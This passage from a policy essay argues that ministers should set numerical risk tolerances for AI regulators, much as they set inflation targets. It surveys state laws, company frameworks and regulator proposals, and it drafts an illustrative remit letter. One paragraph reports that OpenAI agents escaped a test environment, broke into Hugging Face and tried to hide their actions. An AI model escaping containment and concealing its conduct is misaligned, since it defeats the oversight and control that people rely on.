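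Choosing what to count was also a value judgement. The accident at Three Mile Island, which prompted the goals, destroyed a reactor and frightened much of the country. But it killed nobody at the time, so it would hardly have counted under goals that measure only deaths.

### Longer lists and weaker tests

The table compares the position of each body.

| Expert body | Number for the main goal | Who chose it | What the body must do with its instructions |
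|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2% inflation | The Chancellor | Pursue the target |
| FPC | None for the risk of a crisis; a 13% benchmark for bank capital | The committee chose the benchmark | Answer each recommendation, with reasons if it refuses |
| FCA | None for tolerable failure in the Treasury's letters | Nobody | Have regard to the government's policy and reply each year |
| NRC | 0.1% of the other risks to a plant's neighbours | The commissioners | Protect the public adequately; the number itself is guidance |

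In Britain, the letters without a measurable target contain more requests and interfere more with the experts' methods. One reason is that extra requests seem harmless. If the MPC kept interest rates low to help homebuyers, inflation would eventually rise and everyone would see the harm. If the FPC allows more large mortgages, it may raise the chance of a crisis from 2% to 2.2% a year without anyone noticing.

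Another reason is that a minister who cannot judge results has to look at actions instead. Walsh's ideal contract could leave every decision to the central banker because the banker could be judged by inflation. Healey has no such measure for the FPC, so it is understandable that he takes an interest in the mortgage limit, which is one of the few parts of the FPC's work he can see.

The lack of a measurable target cannot fully explain why remit letters add extra causes, because letters to the MPC, which has such a target, have also added causes such as net zero. But the MPC can still cite a numerical target that ranks above those causes when they conflict with it.

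A regulator without a clear order of priorities has to choose one for itself. In a House of Lords debate, a speaker complained that some regulators had too many objectives for Parliament to judge their performance (Parallel Parliament, *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)*, 2024). The speaker's example was Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, which had put low bills ahead of investment in an ageing network, a choice ministers could have made openly. Lord Hollick, who chaired the inquiry behind the debate, was especially concerned that governments had failed to settle political questions for regulators and had "instead interfered in their day-to-day workings", according to WiredGov.

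Hollick's complaint is also the best argument for letters like those to the FPC. Ministers will try to influence regulators whether or not they can measure the results, and it is better that they do so through a published list than a private phone call. The Institute for Government, a think tank in London, similarly argued that a government unhappy with how it has delegated a responsibility should change the law instead of trying to influence decisions behind the scenes. Healey sent copies of his FPC letter to the chairs of three parliamentary committees. Anyone can compare it with Reeves's letter and see that he asks for further work on the mortgage limit, for which she had only offered thanks. Members of Parliament can ask him why, and can ask Bailey whether the FPC would have done the same without the letter.

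Publication also gives the FPC some protection. If it thinks more large mortgages would be dangerous, it can explain why in a reply that the Treasury has to lay before Parliament, and a Chancellor who persisted would be responsible for the consequences. The committee would be in an even stronger position if the Chancellor had stated how much risk of a crisis he would accept, because it could then show that his request for more lending conflicted with that limit.

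## Who decides today how much AI risk is acceptable?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly decide for themselves how much risk to accept. California, New York and the European Union require them to put their limits in writing, but no government appears to have stated what probability of a serious AI accident is acceptable. John Healey's letter to the Financial Policy Committee is typical. In it, he asked the committee to understand AI risks better but did not set a limit on them.

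### Limits that companies write for themselves

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first company safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. Each framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will apply once a model has those capabilities.

OpenAI's version of April 2025 covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Before releasing a model with one of the listed capabilities, OpenAI must judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, and it also decides what counts as sufficient. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, the company has both goal independence and instrument independence, though no legislature granted it either.

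A company can also loosen its own limit. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had expected companies to revise their frameworks often, because AI companies tend to release products early and improve them later. It suggested that critics focus less on the frameworks' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether those companies resolve the questions the frameworks leave open.

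That is good advice about methods, since a company should replace a test that no longer works, but it is less convincing about the limit itself. A developer that relaxes its limit when a competitor gets ahead resembles Don Brash and Bill Birch, who raised New Zealand's inflation ceiling in 1996 after the Reserve Bank had breached it, though they at least had to publish an agreement between a minister and a Governor.

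Companies sometimes voluntarily act more cautiously, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has delayed training its next model. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September.

The White House has so far encouraged this approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. An auditor can check whether a company has kept to its own limit, but the limit itself may still be a bad one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up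 the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

### The harms named in law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, for example if a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's control.

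New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced much of the text with California's wording, including its threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

Neither state sets a limit on how likely such an incident may be. California's definition covers any "foreseeable and material" risk but puts no figure on "material". Suppose five developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe of this size. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 5%. If each accepts 1 in 100,000, it is about 0.05%. The legal definition of a catastrophe is the same in both cases, although the first group takes 100 times as much risk.

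Nobody sets a limit on the total risk either, because each developer assesses only its own models. If the number of developers accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance rose from five to ten, the ten-year risk would almost double to 9.5%, even though no company had relaxed its standards.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's criteria for reactors, by contrast, limit the probability of core damage. Without that limit, an operator could not know how many backup generators to install.

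California instead requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which is an improvement on voluntary promises that a company could quietly ignore. But the penalty may encourage vague commitments, because a company complies if it follows a loose framework and breaks the law if it falls slightly short of a strict one.

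The original New York bill came closer to setting a tolerance. It would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, probably after an accident, but a developer could not have decided it alone. The amendments removed the ban.

A definition based on deaths and damage can also miss events that people care about. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Nobody died, and the reported damage was far less than $1 billion. Like the Three Mile Island accident, the break-in alarmed people mainly because of what it suggested might happen next.

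The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is more detailed about procedure but leaves the same decision to the company. A provider that signs it must assess certain risks, including loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons. It must set its own criteria for accepting each risk, justify them, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if the risks meet those criteria. The European Commission can question the criteria when it enforces the AI Act, the law behind the code, but it has not published a level of risk that every provider must stay below.

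### Two institutes without regulatory powers

Britain and the United States both have government bodies that could advise on how much AI risk to tolerate. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute's nearest equivalent to a remit letter is a policy paper that the department's Secretary of State presented to Parliament in November 2023. The paper gave the institute three tasks: testing advanced AI systems, conducting research and sharing information. It also said that the institute was not a regulator.

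In February 2025 Peter Kyle, who then held the post, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and directed it towards crime and national security. He could do this without a new law, just as a minister can change an inflation target. But Kyle chose subjects for the institute to study and did not state how much risk the government would accept in any of them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, gave the center its present name and role in a June 2025 statement. He told it to make voluntary testing agreements with companies and to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In its AI Action Plan, published the following month, the administration asked the center to evaluate the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, in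 partnership with their developers. The AI law database AGORA reproduces the plan in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model. If the British institute found that a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, it could warn the company and ministers, but there would be no agreed level of risk to compare the finding with. Similarly, a Monetary Policy Committee without an inflation target could forecast inflation of 4%, but it would have no agreed standard for deciding whether that was too high.

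| Arrangement | What the government specifies | What the developer decides | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The size of a catastrophe; duties to publish and report | How likely it may be; the safeguards | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice | Which risks to assess and how to document them | When a risk is acceptable; the safeguards | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
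| AI Security Institute | Subjects for testing and research | Whether to release a model | None |
| CAISI | Subjects for testing | Whether to release a model | None |

### Amodei's power to block training

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published rival plans for outside testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares who could stop a release under each plan. OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block one. Anthropic's plan is closer to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail. The institute pointed out that policymakers would have to do much of the work to make OpenAI's plan function, including defining the thresholds.

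Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* did not define them either. It would let the government block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) extended the idea in November, outlining legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. As Parekh summarises it, the government could block an internal training run as well as a public release. Amodei reasons that a model can be stolen or go wrong before anyone sells it. A qualified agency would hold back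 models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards, and would have to follow a defined procedure so that its decisions were not arbitrary or secret.

Amodei's outline would take the final decision away from the developer, but probably give it to the agency. Setting a threshold that combines capabilities with safeguards requires a judgement about how much risk should remain. If the agency chooses the threshold, it will have goal independence, as the Federal Reserve did when it chose 2% inflation. The outline would allow a minister to set the acceptable level of risk, but it does not give a minister that job.

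Amodei also wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disputed this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argued that very small risks would require many years of slower development and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. They disagree about how hard the technical problem is, but the disagreement is harder to resolve because "very small" has not been given a number. A slowdown in one country might be enough for someone who accepts a 1% chance of disaster and far too little for someone who accepts 0.01%, even if they agree on every technical question.

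Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, to be raised only as safeguards are shown to work. Parekh notes that they gave the government no role in setting or enforcing the limits.

David Karpf, a critic of the AI industry, doubts that it can restrain itself. Amodei had earlier compared evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervisors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The power to block training proposed in the November outline partly answers this objection. But the head of a regulated company is still proposing the terms, so the outline does not fully answer the question in Karpf's title.

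American federalism complicates the choice of who should decide. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, quotes him approvingly on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). If companies release the same model throughout the country, the strictest large state might in practice set the limit for everyone. A bipartisan House proposal in June would instead have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). That would return more of the decision to developers unless Congress set its own risk tolerance.

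Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any law must also get past a president who prefers light regulation. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that this is a chance for a narrow law that deals with the main concerns without holding back innovation.

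### A limit set by Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would put part of the limit directly into law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

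For those systems, the tolerance would be zero. Elected politicians would have made the decision openly, and no regulator or minister could relax it. But if the definition proved too broad, Congress would have to pass another law to fix it, much as New Zealand's parliament had to change the law to add its central bank's employment objective and again to remove it.

The first part of the definition may already be too broad. AI systems now match or exceed most people at programming, mathematics and many other kinds of work, so a court would have to decide how many tasks count as "a broad range". An official would also have to judge whether a weaker system could "easily" become a stronger one. Courts and officials would still have considerable discretion over which systems the ban covers, even though it leaves them none over how much risk to accept.

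For other advanced AI, the bill would pause development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes this pause as temporary and the ban on superintelligence as permanent. Congress would therefore set the limit itself only for superintelligence, and the regulator would presumably decide how safe other models had to be once the pause ended.

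Other bills have moved slowly. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act, and after the Hugging Face break-in he wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

### Who should define "safe"?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of regulator on 14 July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms pay for and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises. Companies would submit their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States.

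In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that this model could work but worry about who would pay. They point out that before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the firms whose products they rated, and public trust in the ratings suffered. They therefore want to separate three functions. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations, and only money from outside the industry would fund the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.

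This would protect the definition from one kind of pressure, but it doesn't establish who has the right to choose it. A foundation or a university may have no financial interest in AI, but it has no more authority than Google to decide what risk the public should bear. Nguyen and colleagues address legitimacy by reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and they warn that people will not trust a body that ignores their concerns about jobs and privacy. But they do not ask an elected official to approve the definition.

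They are more persuasive about measurement. They would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model, because companies change their models often and a certificate for one version may soon be out of date. They would also state plainly that early evaluations are provisional, because existing tests carry uncertainty that nobody reports. Anyone who writes a tolerance for AI risk will face the same problem, since a limit of 1 in 100,000 is of little use if evaluators cannot distinguish it from 1 in 1,000.

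### Private regulators working to public goals

The proposal that comes closest to separating goals from means is in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). The paper starts from the premise that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while industry bodies lack the democratic authority to decide what the rules should achieve. Gillian Hadfield was then at the University of Toronto and OpenAI, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic.

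They proposed that governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. An outcome could be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI system approves, or a principle, such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents among self-driving cars. Each regulator would choose its own methods, and the government would check whether it was achieving the outcome.

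Suppose a government allows no more than one fraudulent approval in 10,000 transactions. One regulator might inspect a bank's records each month, while another might run software that samples transactions continuously. If the second catches more fraud at a lower cost, banks will switch to it, and the government only has to count the fraud, without needing to understand the software.

This division of roles is much like that in an inflation target, with competing private regulators in place of a central bank. But when harm is rare, as with financial crises, the government can learn little from outcomes about which regulators are careful. Companies would prefer a lax regulator if it was cheaper, and by the time a catastrophe exposed the laxity, it would be too late to withdraw the regulator's licence. For catastrophic risks, the government would therefore have to judge regulators by something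 that happens more often, such as how many deliberately planted faults they find.

No government appears to have adopted the plan in full, but parts of it have appeared in later proposals. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, but it did not become law that year. Amodei's November outline would let the government license third parties to test models. Dean Ball's proposal, which credits Hadfield and Clark, keeps the competing private regulators but makes participation voluntary.

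### The case against a central regulator

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against having a single government regulator. AI companies would know more than the regulator and might come to shape its rules, but Ball worries at least as much about the groups whose incomes AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. With one agency in control, they would all know where to lobby for rules that protect their work, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI system's output.

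Ball has practical objections too. A regulator of AI would need to use AI well, and government agencies usually adopt new technology late. Congress might also underfund it. Ball cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export limits on AI chips but lacks the money and computer systems to do so effectively, even though both parties support the policy. Companies might be unwilling to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them.

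Ball proposes instead that the government authorise several private bodies, and that a developer could choose to meet the standards of one of them. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for it. A developer that stayed out would remain under ordinary liability law, where a court decides after an accident whether the company took reasonable care.

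Ball's political argument partly supports a remit. Ball writes that weighing special interests against society's is "a fundamentally *political*" task for legislatures, not a technical agency. If an elected politician set the limit on risk, the regulator would have less to decide, and lobbyists would have to make their case to the politician in public. They could still influence individual rules, but the regulator could refuse a rule that did nothing to keep risk within the limit.

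The practical objections are harder to answer, because a letter from a minister does not give a regulator money or engineers. But Ball's plan leaves unclear how much risk is acceptable. Competing private bodies could apply different standards of care, and developers would have a reason to choose the least demanding one that still protected them from lawsuits. Ball's safeguards against this depend on the government knowing how low a standard is too low. Ball prefers an agreed process to an agreed goal, on the model of a constitution. That approach suits problems nobody can foresee, but it suits catastrophic risk less well because the people who would bear the risk have no say in which body a developer chooses.

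### A missing comparison

No one appears to have published a proposal to use remit letters as a model for AI regulation, or to have a minister set a tolerance for AI risk as a Chancellor sets the inflation target. Writers on AI often borrow other ideas from finance. Hassabis drew on the self-regulation of brokers, and Amodei on the supervisors who work inside banks. Ball briefly mentions a "Compute Reserve" that would resemble a central bank and adjust how much computing power is available to the world market. This idea copies a central bank's instruments but leaves open who would set the reserve's goals.

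## What would a remit letter to an AI safety regulator say?

The letter below is an illustration with invented figures, and nobody has proposed it. It assumes that the British Parliament has created an AI Safety Authority and given it the power to license the training and release of the most capable AI systems.

### An illustrative draft

> To the Chair of the AI Safety Authority, from the Secretary of State
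>
> 1. *Statutory objective.* Parliament has asked you to protect the public from catastrophic harm by advanced AI. This letter defines that objective.
> 2. *Target.* The chance of an incident that kills 1,000 or more people in any year should be no higher than 1 in 10,000 for any one developer's systems, and 1 in 2,000 for all developers' systems together.
> 3. *Measure.* An independent panel will estimate both figures every three months, compared with a world without advanced AI. You will use the average of its members' estimates and publish the full range.
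> 4. *Secondary objective.* Subject to the target, you will support the early and wide use of AI.
> 5. *Trade-off.* Even when risk is below the limits, you will require a further safeguard unless it costs more than ten times the value of the harm it is likely to prevent. If a developer's risk is below 1 in a million, you will require nothing more.
> 6. *Reopening the target.* You may ask me for a new target if a new kind of harm appears or an international agreement sets a different limit. A rival's release is not a reason to raise the limits.
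> 7. *Reporting.* You will write to me publicly within 14 days if the panel's estimate exceeds either limit, a system escapes its developer's control, or a developer refuses you access. I will reply within 14 days.
> 8. *Renewal.* I will review this letter after a year, or sooner if the length of task that AI systems can complete has grown fourfold. I may lower the limits at any time, but I will raise them only after publishing your advice and giving Parliament 60 days to object.
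> 9. *Instruments.* You alone will choose tests, licence conditions and pauses. I will not direct you about any named company or system.

### What Parliament would have to settle first

The Act behind this letter would serve the same purpose as the Bank of England Act. It would name the goal, rank it above the benefits of AI and leave the minister to set the numerical target. It would also have to give the regulator its licensing power. Without that power, the regulator would have a target but lack its main tool for meeting it, like a central bank that could not set interest rates.

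Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, argues that new institutions are hard to change once governments have set them up, so an AI body's first design will constrain later policy. Experts also disagree about how AI will develop. Both points favour a broad objective in the Act. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found wide agreement among 166 experts that computing power alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. This is a reason not to define dangerous systems in the Act by the computing power used to train them, even though it is easy to measure. Some respondents to a public consultation that ran alongside the survey also warned that limits of this kind quickly become outdated, and a regulator can replace an outdated limit much faster than Parliament can.

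However, the ranking of safety above benefits should be set in the Act. If a minister could reverse it by letter, companies that wanted a laxer regulator would only have to persuade one person.

### A ceiling on the chance of harm

The draft's target is what Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a risk threshold, a direct statement of how much risk is too much. They consider it more principled than a limit on what a model can do, because it concerns the harm itself. A minister can also explain it to voters without describing how a model works. If five developers all operated at the ceiling, the country would have about a 1 in 200 chance of an incident in a decade, and people can argue about whether the benefits of AI are worth that risk.

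Aviation has a limit of this kind. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The paper points out that the agency, not the companies it regulates, chose the figure.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, urges caution about the comparison with aviation under the heading "Beware the analogy". Airlines fly so much that regulators can learn from experience. If a country's airlines flew 50 million hours a year at exactly the permitted rate, they would have one such failure every 20 years on average, and many smaller faults that engineers could study in the meantime. An AI regulator would have less experience to learn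 from, because there are few AI developers and the harm in the draft may never have happened before.

Suppose five developers each have a 1 in 10,000 risk of an incident per year. Ten years makes 50 developer-years, so the chance that the decade passes without an incident is 0.9999^50, or 99.5%. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is 0.999^50, which is still 95.1%.

After ten years without an incident, someone who started out thinking the two levels of risk equally likely would be only 51% confident that the regulator had met its target. It would take about 665 such years for the evidence to favour the lower risk by 20 to 1. An incident would be much stronger evidence, because it is about ten times as likely at the higher risk, but at least 1,000 people would already have died.

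Inflation is far easier to check, because the Office for National Statistics publishes a figure every month. Suppose a committee secretly aimed for 3% instead of 2%, and each year's inflation was typically within one percentage point of 3%. The ten-year average would typically be within about a third of a point of 3%, so outsiders could tell that the committee had not been aiming for 2%.

A probability ceiling therefore works as a statement of the goal, but the regulator cannot use it to judge results. The regulator needs another standard to apply when a developer asks for a licence.

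### Limits on capabilities without matching safeguards

A second kind of target would forbid developers from releasing a model with a dangerous capability unless its safeguards were good enough. Companies already have limits like this. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these limits as points, fixed in advance, at which a model needs closer inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards.

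Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first state how much risk it will accept, then use that to set its capability limits, and rely mainly on the capability limits when it makes decisions. They would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies mostly use capability limits instead of stating how much risk they will accept, which makes it hard to say why a given safeguard is strong enough.

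A hypothetical example shows how a regulator could use the ceiling to work out how effective a developer's safeguards must be. Suppose ten groups a year would try to use a developer's model to make a biological weapon capable of killing 1,000 people. Without safeguards, the model would give each group a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so the yearly risk would be about 1 in 100. To reduce it to 1 in 10,000, the safeguards would have to stop 99% of attempts.

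Evaluators can test this before the model is released. Safeguards that let through 1% of attempts would have only about a 5% chance of stopping 300 independent attempts in a row. If evaluators make 300 such attempts and all fail, the regulator has fairly good evidence that the safeguards meet the standard.

The ceiling also has to cover other causes of disaster, such as cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. If the regulator divided it equally among four kinds of harm, each would get 1 in 40,000, and the safeguards against biological weapons would have to stop 99.75% of attempts. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks tend to judge each risk separately and seldom explain how to add them up.

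The assumptions are the weak point of this calculation. If 100 groups tried instead of ten, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of attempts even before the division, and testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts to show it. Real attackers also keep looking for methods that testers have not thought of. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have built nine models of cyberattack risk by breaking attacks into steps in this way, but there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. A regulator could calculate a figure for that risk, but it would rest mostly on expert opinion.

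*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that nuclear power and aviation start from fixed rules about particular accidents that a design must withstand, then use probabilities to look for combinations the rules missed. An AI regulator could likewise require every licensed developer to show that it can shut a system down, whatever the estimated risk. It could then, as the paper suggests, compare the developer's risk model with the minister's ceiling before granting a licence.

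The regulator should write the capability limits. A minister who put them in the letter would be choosing the means, and would probably have to rewrite them several times a year. Some companies may resist tying these limits to a public ceiling on risk. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, private-sector experts were roughly neutral about basing capability limits on risk limits, averaging −0.08 on a scale from −2 to 2, while the other experts averaged 0.70.

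### Incidents and outside examinations

A third possibility is to set a target for something countable, such as the number of incidents or the share of large training runs that outsiders have examined. In the same survey, the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the most support, with an average of 1.56. Counts are the easiest targets for outsiders to verify, but they can be a poor guide to safety.

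Suppose 50 incidents occur in one year, and a regulator detects 20% of them and reports ten. The next year 40 occur, but the regulator has improved its monitoring and detects 75% of them, so it reports 30. Incidents have fallen by a fifth, but reported incidents have tripled. If the minister's target were fewer reported incidents, the regulator could meet it by monitoring less carefully.

The share of training runs examined is harder to distort but may mean little to the public. METR, an independent evaluator, had unusually good access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. A regulator would count the assessment as an examination, although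 outsiders could not follow its reasoning.

| Form of target | Example | What outsiders can check | Main weakness | Who should set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the chance of harm | 1 in 10,000 a year per developer | Very little from results | Depends on estimates | The minister |
| Capability limit with safeguards | No release unless safeguards stop 99% of attempts | Test results | May miss new methods of attack | The regulator |
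| Observable measure | Outsiders examine 95% of large training runs | The count | Only loosely linked to harm | The regulator, as an indicator |

The draft uses all three. The minister sets the ceiling, the regulator turns it into capability limits, and the regulator has to explain itself when certain observable events occur. The American nuclear safety goals have a similar structure, except that the commissioners chose the goal as well as the engineering criteria.

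### Whose estimate counts?

The draft gives the risk estimate to a panel separate from the regulator because, as Koessler and colleagues warn, whoever has to meet a risk limit has an incentive to underestimate the risk. That applies to a regulator as well as to a company. For the same reason, the Bank of England does not compile the inflation figure by which people judge it.

The draft also specifies what the panel must compare AI systems with. Many developers measure only the risk a new model adds to what already exists. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines its limits by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already poses may hardly count. If each new model could add 10% to the existing risk, ten models in succession would multiply it by 2.6, even though each met the standard. Ziosi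 and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" problem. Always comparing with a world without advanced AI avoids the problem, though that world becomes harder to imagine each year.

Critics could object that experts disagree too much for any estimate to be useful. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%.

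These disagreements are about the size of the risk, while the letter sets how much risk is acceptable. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both accept a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 and still disagree about whether anyone was meeting it, and that disagreement would decide what the regulator does. The survey question had no deadline, but if the 5% is spread over 50 years, the risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is twice the draft's ceiling for all developers together, and for a far worse outcome than 1,000 deaths. The median researcher's answer could therefore imply that the regulator should stop most development, whereas LeCun's would let it approve everything.

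The minister can't make the experts agree but can decide how to combine their estimates. Suppose five of the panel's ten members put a developer's yearly risk at 1 in a million, four at 1 in 100,000 and one at 1 in 100. The median estimate is about 1 in 180,000, well below the ceiling. The mean is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the ceiling. The choice between them depends on how cautious the country wants to be when experts disagree, so the minister should make it in the letter.

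One alarmed expert can greatly raise the average estimate but has little effect on the median. With either measure, whoever appoints the panel has a good deal of power. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried, so a panel of machine-learning specialists would probably reach different answers from one made up of safety researchers. Parliament should approve the panel's members, who should publish their individual estimates.

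### Weighing safeguards against benefits

If the regulator had only an upper limit on risk, it would have reason to push risk as close to zero as it could and refuse useful systems. The European Central Bank had a milder version of this problem when it defined price stability as inflation below 2%. The draft addresses the problem by giving the regulator a secondary objective to support the use of AI, and by setting a lower limit of 1 in a million, below which the regulator must stop adding requirements.

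British nuclear regulation has two similar thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues report that it treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". For risks in between, safety regulation commonly requires reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The draft uses the same figures but is much more lenient, because it applies them to an incident that kills at least 1,000 people.

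Chancellors have never told the Monetary Policy Committee how much output to give up for lower inflation. An AI minister has more reason to state the trade-off, because people could not infer it later from results. Suppose a safeguard would cut a developer's yearly risk of an incident that kills 1,000 people from 8 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. If the government values preventing each death at £2 million, the safeguard prevents an expected £80,000 of harm a year. Under the draft, the regulator would require the safeguard if it cost up to ten times that amount, or £800,000 a year.

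But if the incident would kill a million people, the same safeguard would be worth requiring at up to £800 million a year. The answer depends far more on the assumed size of the disaster than on the minister's multiplier of ten. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions with this much uncertainty, and the example supports their view. A real letter would need lower ceilings for larger disasters, so that the regulator did not rely on one calculation for all of them. Experts in the Schuett survey also tended to reject a single limit for unacceptable risk.

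The secondary objective needs to stay short. If one minister added medicine to it and the next added exports, the regulator would soon have a long list, like the one Chancellors send to the Financial Policy Committee.

### A yearly letter and a faster technology

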